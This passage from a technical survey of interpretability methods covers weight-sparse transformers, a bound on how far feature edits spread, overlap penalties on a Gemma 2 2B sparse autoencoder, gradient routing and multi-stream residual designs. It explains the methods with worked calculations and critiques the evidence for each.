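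A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both in training and in use. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this limit as a challenge.

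Researchers also dispute whether the circuits show what the full model does. Gao and colleagues accept that replacing the rest of the model with averages is an imperfect test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the case for readability to single weights, but it cites a 2026 post titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) treats these models as a controlled testbed for interpretability research, where the compute they require matters less.

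A sparse model could also serve as a modular description of a dense one if the translation between their activations were accurate enough. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with maps that translate between their activations before every sublayer. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. An edit for a second task worked less well.

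### A limit on how far an edit spreads

Non-interference can also be a direct training goal. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, first calculated how overlap between features affects an edit. Suppose each feature has a direction w of length 1 and a reader that uses the same direction. Raising feature j by δ then changes the reading of every other feature k by δ (w_j · w_k). With m features, the squared changes to the other readings add up, on average over the edited feature, to

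δ² (m − 1) μ

where μ is the mean squared overlap between two different features. For three directions at 120 degrees, μ is 0.25, so an edit of size 1 gives 0.5. This is correct, since the other two readings each change by −0.5.

The theorem extends this to the model's output. It compares the probabilities that the model gives after an edit with those it would give if every reading were free of interference. If K randomly chosen features are active, and their strengths are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the average squared difference is at most

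½ a² (m − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

where a is the most that the output matrix can stretch a vector. The proof has four steps:

1. The error in the readings is the interference that was already there plus the spill-over from the edit. Their average squared sizes are (m − 1)μKσ² and (m − 1)μδ².
2. The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths.
3. The output matrix multiplies the length of the error by at most a.
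4. Turning logits into probabilities at least halves the length of the error, which divides its square by 4. Together with the factor of 2 from the second step, this gives the ½.

The bound falls in proportion to μ, so reducing overlap limits the damage an edit can do. But the theorem assumes that readers use the writing directions and that the output follows directly from the readings. Garg and colleagues showed that a reader can avoid interference by using a different direction. In a real model, later layers may also amplify or erase the spill-over.

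Miller and colleagues then tried to reduce overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers and a stream width of 2,304. They took an existing sparse autoencoder with 65,536 dictionary entries and trained it further with a penalty λ on squared overlaps. They inserted it after layer 13 and froze the dictionary, so everything later layers receive from that point passes through at most 20 active entries per position. Finally, they adapted the rest of the model to this bottleneck by training small corrections to its attention weights. Both training stages used mathematical word problems.

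No penalty can make the whole dictionary close to orthogonal. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound on (m − 1)μ is 27.4, and random directions would give about 28.4. A penalty can only remove overlap above the bound or leave some entries unused. The strictest penalty probably did both, because it lowered the measured overlap among active features, and the model used only about two thirds as many entries as it did without the penalty. Some of the improved separation may therefore come from representing fewer features.

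To test the effect on edits, Miller and colleagues found 12 dictionary entries that stand for male first names. They put each name into 30 word problems, switched off its entry wherever it was active, and added the entry for one of the other 11 names, which gave 3,960 edited problems. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without it. The penalty did not significantly reduce mathematical accuracy on ordinary or edited problems.

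Two other measures showed smaller effects. The first, text preserved, is the share of the original answer's tokens that remain in the same order after the edit. The second, feature change, is how much the mix of active dictionary entries shifts, so lower is better.

| Penalty λ | Text preserved | Feature change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
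| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Both intermediate penalties did worse than no penalty on these measures, even though name swaps succeeded more often as the penalty increased. The strictest penalty did best on both measures, but its confidence interval for preserved text overlaps slightly with the one for no penalty.

Other tests gave mixed support. When the researchers swapped animals, the new animal appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strictest penalty and 90.6% without it, rates they consider comparable. They learned little from swapping locations, because answers rarely repeat the location. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest also removed the old name more reliably.

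The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of isolation, because a person's name doesn't affect the sums. A harder test would change a quantity in the problem and check that only the calculations depending on it change. Another edit shows that an entry's effect depends on context. When Miller and colleagues replaced the entry for "Mike" with one that normally responds to aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer, 624.

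This method mainly improves one of the four requirements, non-interference, and only after one layer. Freezing the dictionary also fixes the available directions, which should help keep their meaning stable. However, any later component can read any entry, and components in other layers pass information through the ordinary stream. Training took only about 24 hours on four graphics cards, but the researchers measured capability only on mathematics.

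### Confining what a text can change

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a way to control which part of a model learns from particular data. A researcher labels some of the training texts and assigns them to a region of the model, such as certain coordinates of the residual stream. When the model trains on those texts, a mask blocks the gradients that would change other parts.

Suppose a neuron with activation 2 writes to two coordinates, where the gradient of the loss is (0.3, −0.5). With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training changes the neuron's output weights by

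−0.1 × 2 × (0.3, −0.5) = (−0.06, 0.1)

If the text belongs to the first coordinate, the mask (1, 0) changes the gradient to (0.3, 0), and the update becomes (−0.06, 0). The mask affects only the update and leaves the neuron's output on that text unchanged, so the neuron still writes to both coordinates.

Gradient routing restricts access to a region during training, but any component can still read or write the region when the model runs. This is like letting only one team edit a file while every function can still use its data. Other texts can also train the region unless the researcher masks them too, and the method doesn't require the region's directions to be orthogonal to those that other components use.

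Routing could still make a region easier to remove if most of what the model learned from the chosen texts ended up there. But the model might learn similar things from unlabelled texts, so a researcher would have to ablate the region to check whether removing it works. The masks take little extra computation, but they would probably reduce the model's capability by leaving it fewer weights for learning the routed material.

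### Whether extra streams separate anything

Hyper-Connections, the design with several parallel streams, do not assign different roles to the streams. *xHC* (2026) justifies the extra streams as added bandwidth, because a single stream has limited capacity. DeepSeek's variant, which *mHC* (2025) introduced and DeepSeek-V4 uses, even encourages mixing between streams. *mHC* describes its constrained mixing as "a robust feature fusion mechanism".

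Repeated mixing could quickly erase any separation between streams. Suppose each of four streams keeps 90% of its content at every step and passes the rest equally to the other three. After five steps, 62% of what a layer wrote to one stream would still be there. After 25 steps, 27% would be, close to the 25% expected if the content were spread evenly across all four.

Trained models often mix much less than this. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites a study in which the mixing matrices often stayed close to the identity, so each stream carried its content forward almost unchanged. But signals and interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream. Another study it cites found that some streams strongly affected the output, while others with similar content had very little effect. In the paper's own model, fine-tuned with this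 design, some layers mixed all the streams and others hardly mixed them.

So far, the streams look more like extra bandwidth, some of it barely used, than like separate functions. Content can travel separately between layers, but every layer still reads a mixture of all the streams. A stream would be more like a module's private data if only certain components could read or write it.

*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, whereas ordinary training uses the same objective for all of them. This encourages the streams to hold different information, but doesn't by itself restrict which components use each stream.

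*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) directly restricts where each component can write. Attention heads write only to a token stream, which starts with the embeddings, and MLP layers write only to a context stream, which starts empty. Heads also copy content only from the token stream. But queries, keys and MLP layers all read the sum of the two streams, so the separation applies mainly to writing.

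Their design can also divide each stream into one block per head and restrict how information moves between blocks. Every block has its own layer normalisation, so writing to one doesn't rescale the others. In models with 23 to 29 million parameters, fully isolating the blocks in both the heads and the MLP layers raised the loss by about 8%. A milder version, in which heads exchange only scaled copies of whole blocks, raised it by 2.5%. Both increases are measured against a baseline that already had two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%, so the total increase in loss over an ordinary transformer is probably larger than either figure.

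The evidence that the two streams have different functions is weak. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%, which Kerce and Fox take as confirmation of functional separation. But the token stream contains the input, so removing it would greatly harm performance however functions were divided between the streams. Better evidence would be an ability that the model loses when one stream is removed but keeps when the other is removed.
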